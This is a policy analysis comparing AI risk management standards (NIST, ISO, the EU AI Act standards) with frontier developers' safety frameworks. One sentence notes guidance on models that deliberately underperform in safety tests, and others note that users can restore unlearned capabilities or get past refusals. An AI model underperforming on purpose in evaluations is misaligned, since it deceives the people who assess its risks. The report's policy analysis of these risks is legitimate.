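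The 2025 profile goes through the NIST framework one subcategory at a time, adds advice for developers of the largest models and marks nine steps as the minimum. The NIST framework already covers some of the steps, such as tracking important risks that nobody can measure yet. The table lists five additions that point to gaps in the framework. The labels in the last column are not Berkeley's.

| NIST subcategory | What NIST asks for | What Berkeley adds | Kind of gap |
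|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1 | Document intended purposes, users and possible impacts | List foreseeable misuse beyond any intended purpose, such as help with weapons | Missing subject |
| Map 1.5 | Determine the organisation's risk tolerance | Rule out substantial chances of catastrophe; consider what society finds unacceptable; leave a margin of safety | Wrong object; too little detail |
| Map 5.1 | Document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact | Use a scale with severe and catastrophic levels; do not rank risks by likelihood alone | Too little detail |
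| Govern 2.1 | Make roles clear within the organisation | Have each company take on the tasks for which it has the best information or abilities | Missing subject |
| Manage 2.4 | Be able to deactivate a system that behaves differently from its intended use | Before publishing a model's weights, release it in stages and wait for problems to emerge | Outdated technology |

The last row is the clearest case. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it works, and once people have downloaded them, the developer cannot switch off their copies. NIST's advice suits a system that stays under its operator's control, but for a downloadable model, the decision to publish the weights matters much more than the ability to switch the model off.

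Developers sometimes discover a model's abilities only after release, so the worst failure they can foresee may not be the worst possible. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the limit, like those engineers use in other fields.

In their advice on limits, Barrett and colleagues want developers to rule out risks with a "substantial probability" of catastrophic outcomes, but they don't define "substantial". A developer could decide that 1 in 10,000 is not substantial and go ahead. The instruction to consider magnitude counts against that reading, but an assessor would have trouble proving the developer wrong.

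In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) describe applying the first version of their guidance to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They rated how far each model met each step as high, medium or low, or as unclear when they found too little information. For the 2025 version, they ran another trial on newer models.

The 2023 trial is useful mainly for showing what the steps mean in practice. The researchers applied the guidance after the models had come out and relied on public information, so an "unclear" rating may mean that a developer skipped a step or did the work and kept the results private. The researchers had also written the guidance, so the trial does not show whether other assessors would reach the same ratings. In a stronger test, a developer would use the profile before a release and record which decisions it changed.

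### Layers of defence

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, took the NIST framework as a starting point for "defence in depth", the use of several layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any single one. They illustrate the idea with a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process, and three of its four safety mechanisms failed. A single switch prevented the explosion.

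If four layers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. But if one event disables three of them, as in 1961, preventing disaster depends on the fourth layer, which still fails one time in ten. A mapping that lists four controls looks the same in both cases, so an analyst assessing catastrophic risks should also check what could make several controls fail at once.

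Ee and colleagues describe three ways to look for missing layers:

- A functional approach lists the activities an organisation must carry out. The NIST framework works this way, but it can be hard to tell from such a list which threats it covers.
- A lifecycle approach assigns safety work to each stage of development. It can miss activities that cut across all the stages.
- A threat-based approach catalogues the methods of attackers. It suits weapons, cyberattacks and deliberate manipulation, but not a loss of control in which nobody is attacking.

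They recommended starting with the functional approach because it was the most developed. Its main gap was a lack of detail. NIST's catalogue for cybersecurity, SP 800-53, lists 1,000 controls in 20 families, and in 2023 nothing equivalent existed for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published later that year, has 38 controls.

The study also used the functional and lifecycle approaches to assess the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. It found that the commitments needed much more on governance, on pre-deployment reviews that depend on the results of risk assessments, and on monitoring and incident response after deployment. Companies have since published much longer safety policies, so these findings are now mostly of historical interest. They still count in favour of the NIST framework, which was specific enough to help find serious organisational gaps.

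### Models without an intended use

Pouget and Zuhdi compare AI standards with product safety standards, including IEC 61508. That standard assigns a system one of four safety integrity levels according to the risk if it fails, and a table sets out the measures each level requires, so more dangerous products automatically face stricter rules. Pouget and Zuhdi found that AI-specific standards lacked requirements this concrete. IEC 61508 is little help for AI, because its software part recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems.

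For general-purpose models, the biggest obstacle is that conventional standards assess a product against its intended use and foreseeable misuse. A model that can give medical advice and also conduct job interviews would have to meet different requirements for each. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based medical devices obtained the European CE mark without any AI-specific standards. Regulators could judge most of them because the devices did narrow tasks and were trained on well-defined data.

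Pouget and Zuhdi add that discussions of general-purpose AI often cover risks without tying them to a particular scenario, which makes it hard to turn concerns into checks that an assessor can verify. This is a good argument for naming catastrophic risks. Nobody can list every use of a frontier model, but a developer can describe one dangerous scenario, such as a biology graduate with a small laboratory trying to grow a known pathogen, and measure how much the model helps. That test is narrower than most tests of medical advice, and a standard could require it without specifying all of the model's intended uses.

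They recommend that standards bodies clarify how far existing standards apply to general-purpose models and which information developers must pass on to companies that build on them. There is a precedent in medical device software, where IEC 62304 requires a manufacturer that uses off-the-shelf software to assess its safety and, if the supplier's documentation is inadequate, to add its own analysis, tests and controls. This approach would work for many ordinary risks. For catastrophic risks, the model's developer has to do the testing, because a hospital supplier can hardly be expected to test whether the model inside its product could help design a pathogen.

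### Thresholds, rare events and ageing detail

A numerical limit on catastrophic risk might be premature. Aviation regulators can require a failure rate of one in a billion because engineers know how often parts break, but developers have no comparable data on frontier models. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a statistical model for estimating AI risk, notes that the NIST and ISO/IEC documents do not cover how to infer risk from a system's behavior. A statistical model could help estimate the risk of common failures, but there would be few or no catastrophes to fit it to.

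The absence of past catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk is low. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Developers therefore depend on expert judgement, and experts may disagree widely. If their estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the expected toll of the attack in the example ranges from 1,000 deaths a year to one. If a standard set a limit of 1 in 10,000, two honest assessors could disagree about whether the risk exceeds it.

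This is a strong objection to a single compulsory number, but not to limits in general. Barrett and colleagues allow thresholds based on a model's characteristics as well as numerical ones. For example, a developer could commit in advance not to release a model that enables biology graduates to complete a dangerous procedure they would fail without it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such capability thresholds are only a proxy for risk, because they often leave out how many people would attempt an attack and what else would stop them. Even so, an assessor can check whether a model crossed such a threshold, whereas no one can check a bare estimate of 1 in 10,000.

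The other common objection is that detailed guidance ages quickly. Pouget and Zuhdi estimate that updating a standard often takes more than five years. The 2025 version of the Berkeley profile, for example, includes advice on a US executive order that the government revoked in the month of publication, and its examples of frontier models date from August 2024. It also adds material on models that deliberately underperform in safety tests, a danger that a standard finished in 2023 might have missed for years.

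Standards bodies could keep the general process in the standard and put the list of risks and tests in a separate document that they revise every year, as Barrett and colleagues planned to do with their profile. But the standard would have to require developers to use the current list, because otherwise they could follow the process with a list from 2023.

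## Comparing developers' safety frameworks with risk management standards

Developers of frontier models publish frontier safety frameworks, which are their own policies on severe risks, and can revise them much faster than a committee can revise a standard. A typical framework names a few risks, describes the capabilities that would make each one serious, and lists the safeguards the company will apply once a model has those capabilities.

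According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks when thirteen more developers promised to publish theirs by February 2025. The thirteen, which included Zhipu (now Z.ai), made this promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025) listed no public framework for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

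Analysts compare developers' safety frameworks with risk management standards without treating either as the benchmark, so they can find gaps in either.

### The Oxford comparison

The main comparison is *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. It compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, chosen because they were among the most established, with ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. It also draws on ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises standards writers on safety, and ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. It mostly leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of that standard.

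The 23 authors came mostly from universities, think tanks, non-profits and standards organisations. None listed a frontier developer as an employer, and they based their judgements on the frameworks' public text. The file's internal title, "Post-convening memo", suggests that the group met to discuss the work, but the memo describes no meeting. It also gives no scoring rule or measure of how far the authors agreed, so it is best read as structured expert opinion.

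The memo has a section for each of six stages of risk management. The table summarises what each side offers that the other mostly lacks.

| Stage | Developers' frameworks | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management system | Channels for reporting violations and, in some cases, serious incidents; testing by outsiders | Accountable top management with separate oversight; enough resources; continual improvement |
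| Risk criteria | A capability threshold for each named risk | Criteria based on likelihood and consequences, measured consistently |
| Risk identification | A list of severe risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks | A systematic search for sources, events and impacts, with a record of what nobody knows |
| Risk analysis | Quick checks that trigger deeper tests; tests of models equipped with tools | Several techniques used together; checks on whether existing safeguards work; an estimate of the level of risk |
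| Risk evaluation | Results tied to decisions, such as "do not release" | Evaluation before and after safeguards; results that the right level of management validates |
| Risk treatment | AI-specific safeguards, such as misuse filters and staged release | A justified plan; a check of its effects; a decision on the remaining risk |

Many of the gaps in the standards are missing topics, which a committee can fill fairly easily. It could start from *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI led by the AI Standards Lab. The catalogue was written to avoid text under third-party copyright and released into the public domain so that committees can copy from it directly.

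The gaps on the frameworks' side are harder to fill. Capability thresholds are only a proxy for risk, and Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found that frameworks rarely justify them or link them to the likelihood and severity of harm. Anthropic was among the most explicit, explaining that it loosely modelled its safety levels on US rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Even so, it is unclear whether a given level represents as much risk for biological weapons as for automated AI research.

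The criteria for which risks to include can also leave out dangerous ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework considered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with a baseline, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's criteria were similar but did not require the risk to be measurable. Under OpenAI's criteria, a company could drop a serious risk because no one could yet measure it. Both sets of criteria could also miss reversible harm that builds up slowly, such as a decline in users' mental health.

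Guide 51 describes risk analysis in detail but lacks the quick checks, which are useful. Microsoft, for instance, looked for early signs of a dangerous capability and ran a deeper assessment only if it found them. But if a quick check catches 90% of dangerous models, the other 10% never get the deeper assessment. A standard that adopted quick checks should therefore require evidence of how often they miss dangerous models.

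Developers could in turn adopt a rule from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. It lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically checking how the differences could affect safety. Meta used comparable models to decide which tests to run, and Anthropic ran its full assessment when a model was notably more capable than earlier ones. It was unclear from the frameworks whether developers made such a check.

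Matching these documents by keyword can mislead because they use "evaluation" differently. In risk management standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing the estimated risk with the criteria for accepting it, whereas an "evaluation" in a developer's framework is usually a test of a model, which belongs to the earlier stage of risk analysis. A developer could therefore run many evaluations without deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

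### Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Microsoft's 2025 framework provides for safeguards so that "the marginal risks a model may pose are appropriately addressed". Before deployment, the company also considers whether the model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk (risk that remains after safeguards).

Under ISO 31000, a company checks whether its safeguards worked, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and takes further measures if it is not. Guide 51 calls for evaluating the risk both before and after the safeguards are in place. Unlike most of the other developers' frameworks, Microsoft's includes both evaluations, so an analyst would be right to mark this part as a match.

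The two differ, though, in how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose a model is expected to bring €10 billion in benefits a year and, after safeguards, cause €1 billion in harm. It passes a test of whether benefits outweigh risk, but it would fail a €500 million limit on expected harm. ISO 31000 does not set that limit, and a company could write the benefit test into its own criteria. The standard mainly adds a requirement that the company set its criteria first and record how it applied them.

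The other difficulty is the word "marginal", which refers to the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers use very different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each new model may add 10% to the risk of the one before, seven releases can nearly double the risk (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), although each one passes. A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year, would reveal the increase.

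### SaferAI's framework: from a limit on risk to a test score

Campos, Papadatos and their co-authors wrote their framework at SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks. They identified three main weaknesses in developers' policies: no well-defined limit on risk, no quantitative or semi-quantitative assessment, and no systematic search for risks. To address these weaknesses, their framework borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

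A developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. Ideally, it expresses this level as probability multiplied by severity per unit of time. When severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a harmful scenario in words and limit its probability.

The developer then translates the tolerance into two kinds of measurement. Key risk indicators are proxies for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and key control indicators are proxies for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often users get past a model's refusals. When a model crosses the risk threshold, its safeguards must meet the control threshold. If they cannot, the developer has to stop development until they do.

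In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, must protect the model at security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Security levels concern theft of the model, so a real rule would also need an indicator for misuse by ordinary customers.

Any two of the three quantities (the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold) determine the third. In a much simplified version:

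remaining risk = risk without safeguards × (1 − share of attacks blocked)

Suppose the tolerance is 1% a year. If a model without safeguards would have a 4% chance a year of causing the damage, the safeguards must block at least 75% of attacks. If the chance would be 10%, they must block at least 90%. If the best available safeguards block only 80%, the developer cannot go beyond a model whose risk without safeguards is 5% a year. Campos and colleagues expect this last situation to be common, because few safeguards exist for the most consequential risks.

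They treat the tolerance as a total that a developer divides among its risks. Small risks add up. If a developer allowed a 1% yearly chance for each of ten independent disasters, the chance of at least one in a given year would be almost 10%. *Open Problems* found that developers' frameworks mostly accept or reject risks one at a time without stating the total.

A numerical risk tolerance is not necessarily strict, however. One of SaferAI's examples is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, which comes to a 41% chance over five years. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as in aviation, and that until then developers should state their own and consult the public.

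The weakest link is between a test score and real damage. SaferAI suggests asking experts, for example, which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. It concedes that such links are still hard to establish. Later work has made some progress. According to *Open Problems*, researchers broke nine cyberattack scenarios into steps, estimated each step with the help of benchmarks, and combined the results.

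Benchmarks also become less useful once every new model scores close to 100%, because the scores no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. James Gealy of SaferAI discussed this problem in a May 2026 podcast (Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026)).

A standards committee could turn other parts of the framework into requirements immediately, because they need no new science. The executive in charge of the risk process should not be the person who decides to take the risks, and an independent auditor should check both. Developers should also do most of the risk management work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to release.

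### Gaps in standards and gaps in knowledge

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* is the best source for distinguishing what a standards committee could write today from what nobody yet knows how to do. It lists 39 problems across five stages of risk management. Of these, 18 are conflicts with established risk management, 12 are shortcomings in implementation, and eight are problems on which experts lack a scientific or technical consensus. The remaining problem concerns anticipating harms early in a model's life.

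Five of those eight are about risk analysis, two are about safeguards, and one is about whether safeguards work as intended. None concerns planning or the decision to accept a risk. The gaps in knowledge are therefore mostly about measurement, while the disputes about limits are more often about applying or adapting existing methods.

The paper also names who should work on each of the 39 problems. It names standards bodies for 12 of them, including half of the implementation problems but only four of the 18 conflicts and two of the eight problems without consensus. The table gives examples, and its last column is not from the paper.

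| Problem | Label in *Open Problems* | What a standard could do now |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing responsibility when many companies use and modify one model | Conflict with established risk management | Assign each task to the company best able to do it |
| Applying acceptance criteria consistently across developers | Implementation | Require a common format and a safety margin |
| Agreeing on which incidents to report | Implementation | Define them and require a link to corrective action |
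| Giving outside testers enough access without risking theft | No consensus | Set minimum access; secure methods still need research |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from a model for good | No consensus | Require tests of whether the knowledge comes back |
| Predicting real-world harm from test results | No consensus | Require developers to state how uncertain the prediction is |

The fifth row shows the problem with treating a gap in knowledge as a gap in standards. "Machine unlearning" techniques suppress a dangerous capability in most situations, but determined users can restore it through clever prompts or further training. If a standard required developers to remove the capability permanently, honest developers could not comply, and others might pass by using a weak test. A better clause would require a developer to try to recover the capability with a stated amount of effort. If the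 attempt succeeded, the developer would have to make the release decision as though the capability had never been removed.

Established rules do not always transfer to AI, either. Guide 51 ranks safety measures, with inherently safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last. For a language model, the closest equivalent to inherently safe design is keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Emerging evidence in *Open Problems* suggests that this can work for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. The ranking may therefore be suitable for reducing biological weapons risks but not for preventing abusive chatbot responses.

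The labels are debatable. For example, keeping a monitoring system accurate as models and users change is labelled a conflict with established risk management, but solving it will clearly take technical research. The number of problems is also a poor measure of how mature a subject is because, as the paper warns, a stage may have few listed problems only because researchers don't understand it well enough to identify more.

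The table in a gap analysis should include a column that records whether anyone has a working method. If so, the analyst can recommend a clause. Otherwise, the analyst can recommend research and a temporary rule for decisions made before the research gives an answer.

### Who decides what counts as the state of the art

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods for model evaluations and risk modelling. It defines the state of the art as the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology". This is more demanding than the definition in the Commission's standardisation request, under which accepted good practice is enough.

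The Code does not specify how to identify that forefront. In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (memo, 29 April 2026), Eder, Oueslati and colleagues argue that developers' own practice cannot determine it. They want the wider community of experts to judge a measure by whether developers can feasibly adopt it, whether its benefits are proportionate to its burden, and whether independent people can verify the claims made for it.

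A test could become the state of the art before any developer uses it. This could happen if a university developed a test that revealed dangerous capabilities developers' own tests miss, another laboratory reproduced the result, and developers could run the test at a reasonable cost. By contrast, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, another Oxford project, found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures in a draft of the Code. This is good evidence that those measures are feasible, but it does not show that they are the best available.

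Under the memo's proposal, anyone could submit evidence to the Commission's AI Office, which would assess it with help from a scientific panel. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by the memo's co-publisher, adds that the office should keep a register of current measures. This would help analysts, who could cite a dated entry instead of their own view of the literature. The proportionality criterion would remain contentious, because a developer may object far more than a safety researcher to a test that delays a release by a month. The memo leaves the AI Office to issue guidance on assessing effectiveness.

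### How far to trust the comparisons

Framework comparisons go out of date quickly. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues published their comparison on 9 October 2025 using version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, although version 3.0 had come out 17 days earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). ISO reviews its standards every five years, so the column on standards stays current much longer than the column on frameworks. Readers using the comparison today need to check each claim about a company against that company's latest framework.

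A generous analyst could also mark two developers as covering the same heading when their practices are very different. For example, the Future of Life Institute compared how developers look for unknown risks. Meta described workshops in which experts look for new catastrophic outcomes, followed by new tests if they find any. xAI's framework had no process specifically for unknown risks, although it emphasised realistic test environments.

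Even Meta's description of its workshops doesn't show that they take place. To check, an assessor would need records from an actual release, such as the list of participants and the resulting tests. A company may also take steps that its public framework omits, so the fair entry for an omitted step is "not disclosed" rather than "missing".

There is also little evidence that either developers' frameworks or risk management standards work for frontier AI. ISO 31000 and related standards have been used for decades, but mostly in industries with better accident data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management remains limited. The Oxford recommendation to combine the two approaches is sensible, but so far it is supported more by argument than by results.

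The authors also have a stake in the outcome. Gealy co-edits the European risk management standard for the AI Act and edits an international one on testing language models. Ziosi helped draft the Code of Practice, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025). Campos co-wrote both the SaferAI framework and the Oxford comparison, which repeatedly cites that framework, and three people from SaferAI co-wrote *Open Problems*. All three works conclude that developers need explicit limits on risk, but these are not independent findings.

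Their experience also taught them where committees get stuck, and much of what they write is easy to check. The frameworks and ISO 31073, which defines the risk management terms, are free to read. A sceptical reader could start with the claim that frameworks rarely connect their thresholds to likelihood and severity. One sentence making that connection in a company's current framework would be enough to correct the entry for that company.

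## How European standards bodies and lawmakers responded

European institutions responded to the gaps in standards for high-risk AI systems with new standards, a revised standardisation request and a later start date for the law. They cited a gap analysis as the reason for some of these responses. Others only came after one, which is weak evidence that the analysis influenced them, because JTC 21 was going to write standards for the AI Act anyway.

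### A risk standard that planned its own gap analysis

The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, has the clearest link to a gap analysis. In its proposal for the standard, CEN-CENELEC planned to compare existing and upcoming standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, with Article 9 of the Act and to write the missing text.

The proposal does not mention the JRC, which criticised the same two standards, but the JRC could plausibly have influenced the draft. According to the European Commission, some JRC staff can read the committee's documents, and the JRC took part in the February 2025 review of all the drafts.

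Despite the promise to fill gaps, the draft still leaves the provider to decide how much risk is acceptable, though it does correct the "wrong object" gap. The committee knew about this problem with acceptable risk early on. It had set up a separate group on risk acceptability by September 2024, according to an ETUC newsletter on the committee's work.

The proposal also promised checklists of AI-specific risk sources, harms and countermeasures. ETUC reported that by December 2025 the working group had set aside earlier contributions on this subject to finish the standard sooner, and planned to start a separate risk catalogue in 2026. A small company without a risk specialist would probably learn more from such a list than from another description of the risk management cycle. Separating the catalogue from the standard was still reasonable, because a list of risks needs updating far more often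 than a process does.

### The split from ISO and IEC

In 2024, JTC 21 refused to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC. A gap analysis could plausibly have influenced this decision, but the documented link is weaker. The stated reason was the specific European context, which fits the JRC's findings but does not cite them. According to the same ETUC newsletter, much of the committee's "homegrown" work is meant to fill gaps between the Act and the documents available from ISO.

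The committee's internal dashboard, published with the newsletter, shows how it handled some of these gaps. The committee had already adopted ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, on the robustness of neural networks, but noted that it needed another document because this one is a technical report. It also noted that little more content was available, since the subject was "the frontier of research". The committee could draft the requirements that a technical report lacks, but it had to wait for researchers to produce more content.

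The committee continued to cooperate with ISO and IEC after the refusal. In 2024 it was working in parallel with them on logging, a taxonomy of transparency information and the evaluation of language processing systems. ISO led this work. The committee had also voted to adopt the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality directly.

### A separate standard for quality management

The link is stronger for EN 18286, the European quality management standard. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office signalled in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 only partly matched the Act's final text. By September, JTC 21 had approved a proposal for its own standard, with Smith as editor.

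The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman that it had assessed ISO/IEC 42001, found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system, and ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17. The Commission's reply includes no clause-by-clause comparison, so outsiders cannot check how it assessed the administrative clauses that other analysts consider reusable.

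National standards bodies did not accept the first public draft of the European standard. ETUC reported that, in the vote that ended in January 2026, the draft had too little support both by number of members and by the count weighted by population. The draft received 1,288 comments. The editor proposed a response to each, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to settle requests for reconsideration. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announced the approval of the revised text and credited ANEC, which represents consumers, with contributing from the start.

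*BS EN 18286:2026*, an introduction to the standard by the British standards body BSI, tells companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 to use the mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing management system. These companies do not have to start again, and they can use such a mapping to identify which procedures to keep.

### How an annex turns a mapping into a legal claim

Annex Z of a harmonised standard maps the standard's clauses to articles of the Act, much like the mappings in earlier sections. Once the Commission has cited the standard, however, the coverage listed in Annex Z determines where providers benefit from the presumption of conformity.

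A mistake in Annex Z is therefore more serious than one in a consultant's table. Suppose a robustness standard has good clauses on technical faults but none on feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own outputs. Suppose its Annex Z still lists all of Article 15(4) as covered, including the part on feedback loops. A company whose hiring tool learns from decisions the tool influenced could then claim the presumption of conformity, and an authority would have to prove that the company had failed to comply.

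The European Commission's 2025 request sets rules to prevent false claims of coverage. A standard must distinguish the clauses needed for compliance from the rest. If its definition of a term differs from the Act's but does not contradict it, Annex Z must note the difference and state that the Act's definition prevails. If the standard relies on another standard with different objectives, Annex Z must disclose this and require users to interpret the provisions in line with the Act.

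These rules can partly correct a "wrong object" gap. A provider could not dismiss the wrongful rejection of people who have been ill merely because an ISO document defines risk in terms of business objectives. But a sentence in an annex cannot supply a missing test or a limit on wrongful rejections.

### The revised standardisation request

The Commission based its 2023 request on the proposed Act and updated it in June 2025 to follow the adopted text, keeping the same ten areas. In the new version, it asks specifically for harmonised standards and requires progress reports every three months instead of every six. It also still demands a range of technical options, which Tamponi and colleagues had favoured.

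The European Commission attributes the revision to the adoption of the Act and significant delays in drafting. It does not cite a gap analysis, so most of the changes merely coincided with such analyses. The JRC may have influenced one change, the condition that any international standard JTC 21 builds on must fit the Act's purpose and approach. It had criticised ISO/IEC standards on those grounds eight months earlier.

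The sources give different dates for the new deadline. The request gives 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the Commission adopted it. A presentation by JTC 21 in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives August 2026. The later date is more realistic, because no draft had reached public consultation by August 2025.

### Missed deadlines and faster drafting

The standards were originally due in April 2025. In September 2025, JTC 21 expected to deliver the first ones in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, although the high-risk duties were then due to start in August 2026. Even on that schedule, companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards before the duties began.

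JTC 21 told the Council of the EU that the work was complex and the first of its kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts were new to drafting standards. According to ETUC, Commission representatives blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations could be true, because a committee with hundreds of members can still lack people who can write a testable clause on bias.

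To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC shortened their administrative procedures and added resources. At a plenary meeting in November 2025, JTC 21 presented a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. It asked national bodies to submit only good-quality comments that reflected a national consensus.

The Commission also now assesses each requested standard earlier, before the public enquiry, when anyone in a member country can comment. This adds early work but should prevent a committee from spending a year on a text that the Commission then refuses to cite. In late 2025 the Commission returned the cybersecurity draft with a list of necessary improvements, and the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. This is one of the best-documented cases of a gap analysis changing a standard.

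The February 2025 review had already found problems with the drafts' level of detail ("granularity"), structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The European Commission does not specify which drafts had which problems, or whether they had too little detail or too much. It reviewed drafts against a checklist under which requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests should be reproducible.

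Under another criterion on that checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. Taken literally, this criterion would rule out any standard for Article 17, which requires providers to manage their resources. The Commission cited EN 18286 anyway, so it presumably applies it flexibly.

JTC 21 also looks for gaps between its own standards. Its technical coherence forum uses specific examples to check whether provisions that one working group passes to another appear in the second group's draft. Otherwise, each draft could look complete while every group assumes that another has covered the difficult part. The committee has also prepared a technical report on how the standards fit together.

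### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of harmonised standards and other support. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the late preparation of standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

The Omnibus sets fixed dates, as Dhiman explains. The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Systems in regulated products have until August 2028. Negotiators reached agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original start date.

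The Omnibus lists missing standards as a reason for the delay. The published gap analyses plausibly contributed indirectly, because they gave Europe reasons to write its own standards, which took longer than adopting existing ones would have. The law also lists member states' slowness in setting up their governance and conformity assessment frameworks, so companies might have needed more time even if JTC 21 had finished earlier.

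The delay postpones the Act's protections. For example, a job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software in early 2027 cannot yet rely on the provider having a legal duty to test for that error. But an earlier start would have required small providers to choose and defend their own methods for almost every requirement.

Fixed dates are better than a start date tied to the standards. If the law takes effect when the standards are ready, anyone who wants to delay the law has a reason to slow the drafting, even if there is a final cut-off date. With fixed dates, companies that want the presumption of conformity have a reason to help finish the standards.

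### Where the standards stand in December 2026

The table shows the main European documents for each area and the last stage that published sources report.

| Area | European document | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited on 14 October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft went to the Commission in December 2025; a 2026 draft is public |
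| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Drafters aimed to send it to the Commission by mid-June 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft dated November 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1, with ISO/IEC 24970 | Out for comment by June 2026; publication planned for mid-2027 |
| Transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Project dated March 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Due to go to the Commission in early 2026, before public enquiry |
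| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Out for comment in May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Conformity assessment | Framework in preparation | Public enquiry planned for February 2026 |

EN 18286 is the only standard cited so far, so providers have no presumption of conformity for any of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

Some international AI standards are also European standards, including ISO/IEC 22989 on vocabulary and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk. ISO/IEC 42001 seems to have become one too, since BSI calls it "BS EN ISO/IEC 42001", the usual form for the British edition of a European standard. None of them is cited under the Act.

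Standards work on transparency and human oversight may take longer than planned. In February 2026, ETUC still described both topics as part of prEN 18229-1, together with logging, but they have since moved to a separate draft. The logging text can now proceed without waiting for agreement on harder questions, such as how to test whether recruiters correct the mistakes of hiring software.

The timetable for logging is tight. EN 18286 took about two and a half months to go from publication to citation. If the logging standard appears at the end of June 2027 and takes as long, the Commission will cite it in mid-September, about eleven weeks before the duty starts for listed uses. Unless the Commission has extended it, the 2025 request will also expire on 28 February 2027, four months before the standard would appear.

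Some gaps may remain even after JTC 21 publishes everything in the table. The risk draft sets no acceptable levels of harm. The committee decided against a separate document on setting accuracy thresholds and planned to cover the subject in its trustworthiness work. According to its 2024 dashboard, the committee still had to agree with the Commission and the JRC on how deeply to cover it.

The European Commission could fill such gaps itself with common specifications, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. It said it might issue guidance to make up for the delay, and would reconsider common specifications if a finished standard proved inadequate. Guidance would help companies choose a method but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

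### Divergence from international standards

Companies that sell worldwide have reason to worry about separate European standards. Europe now has one standard on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, and will probably soon have another, EN 18228, which differs on whose risks matter. A company that follows both may have to keep two rankings of risks. In the earlier hiring example, a week-long outage comes first in one ranking and the rejection of people who have been ill comes first in the other.

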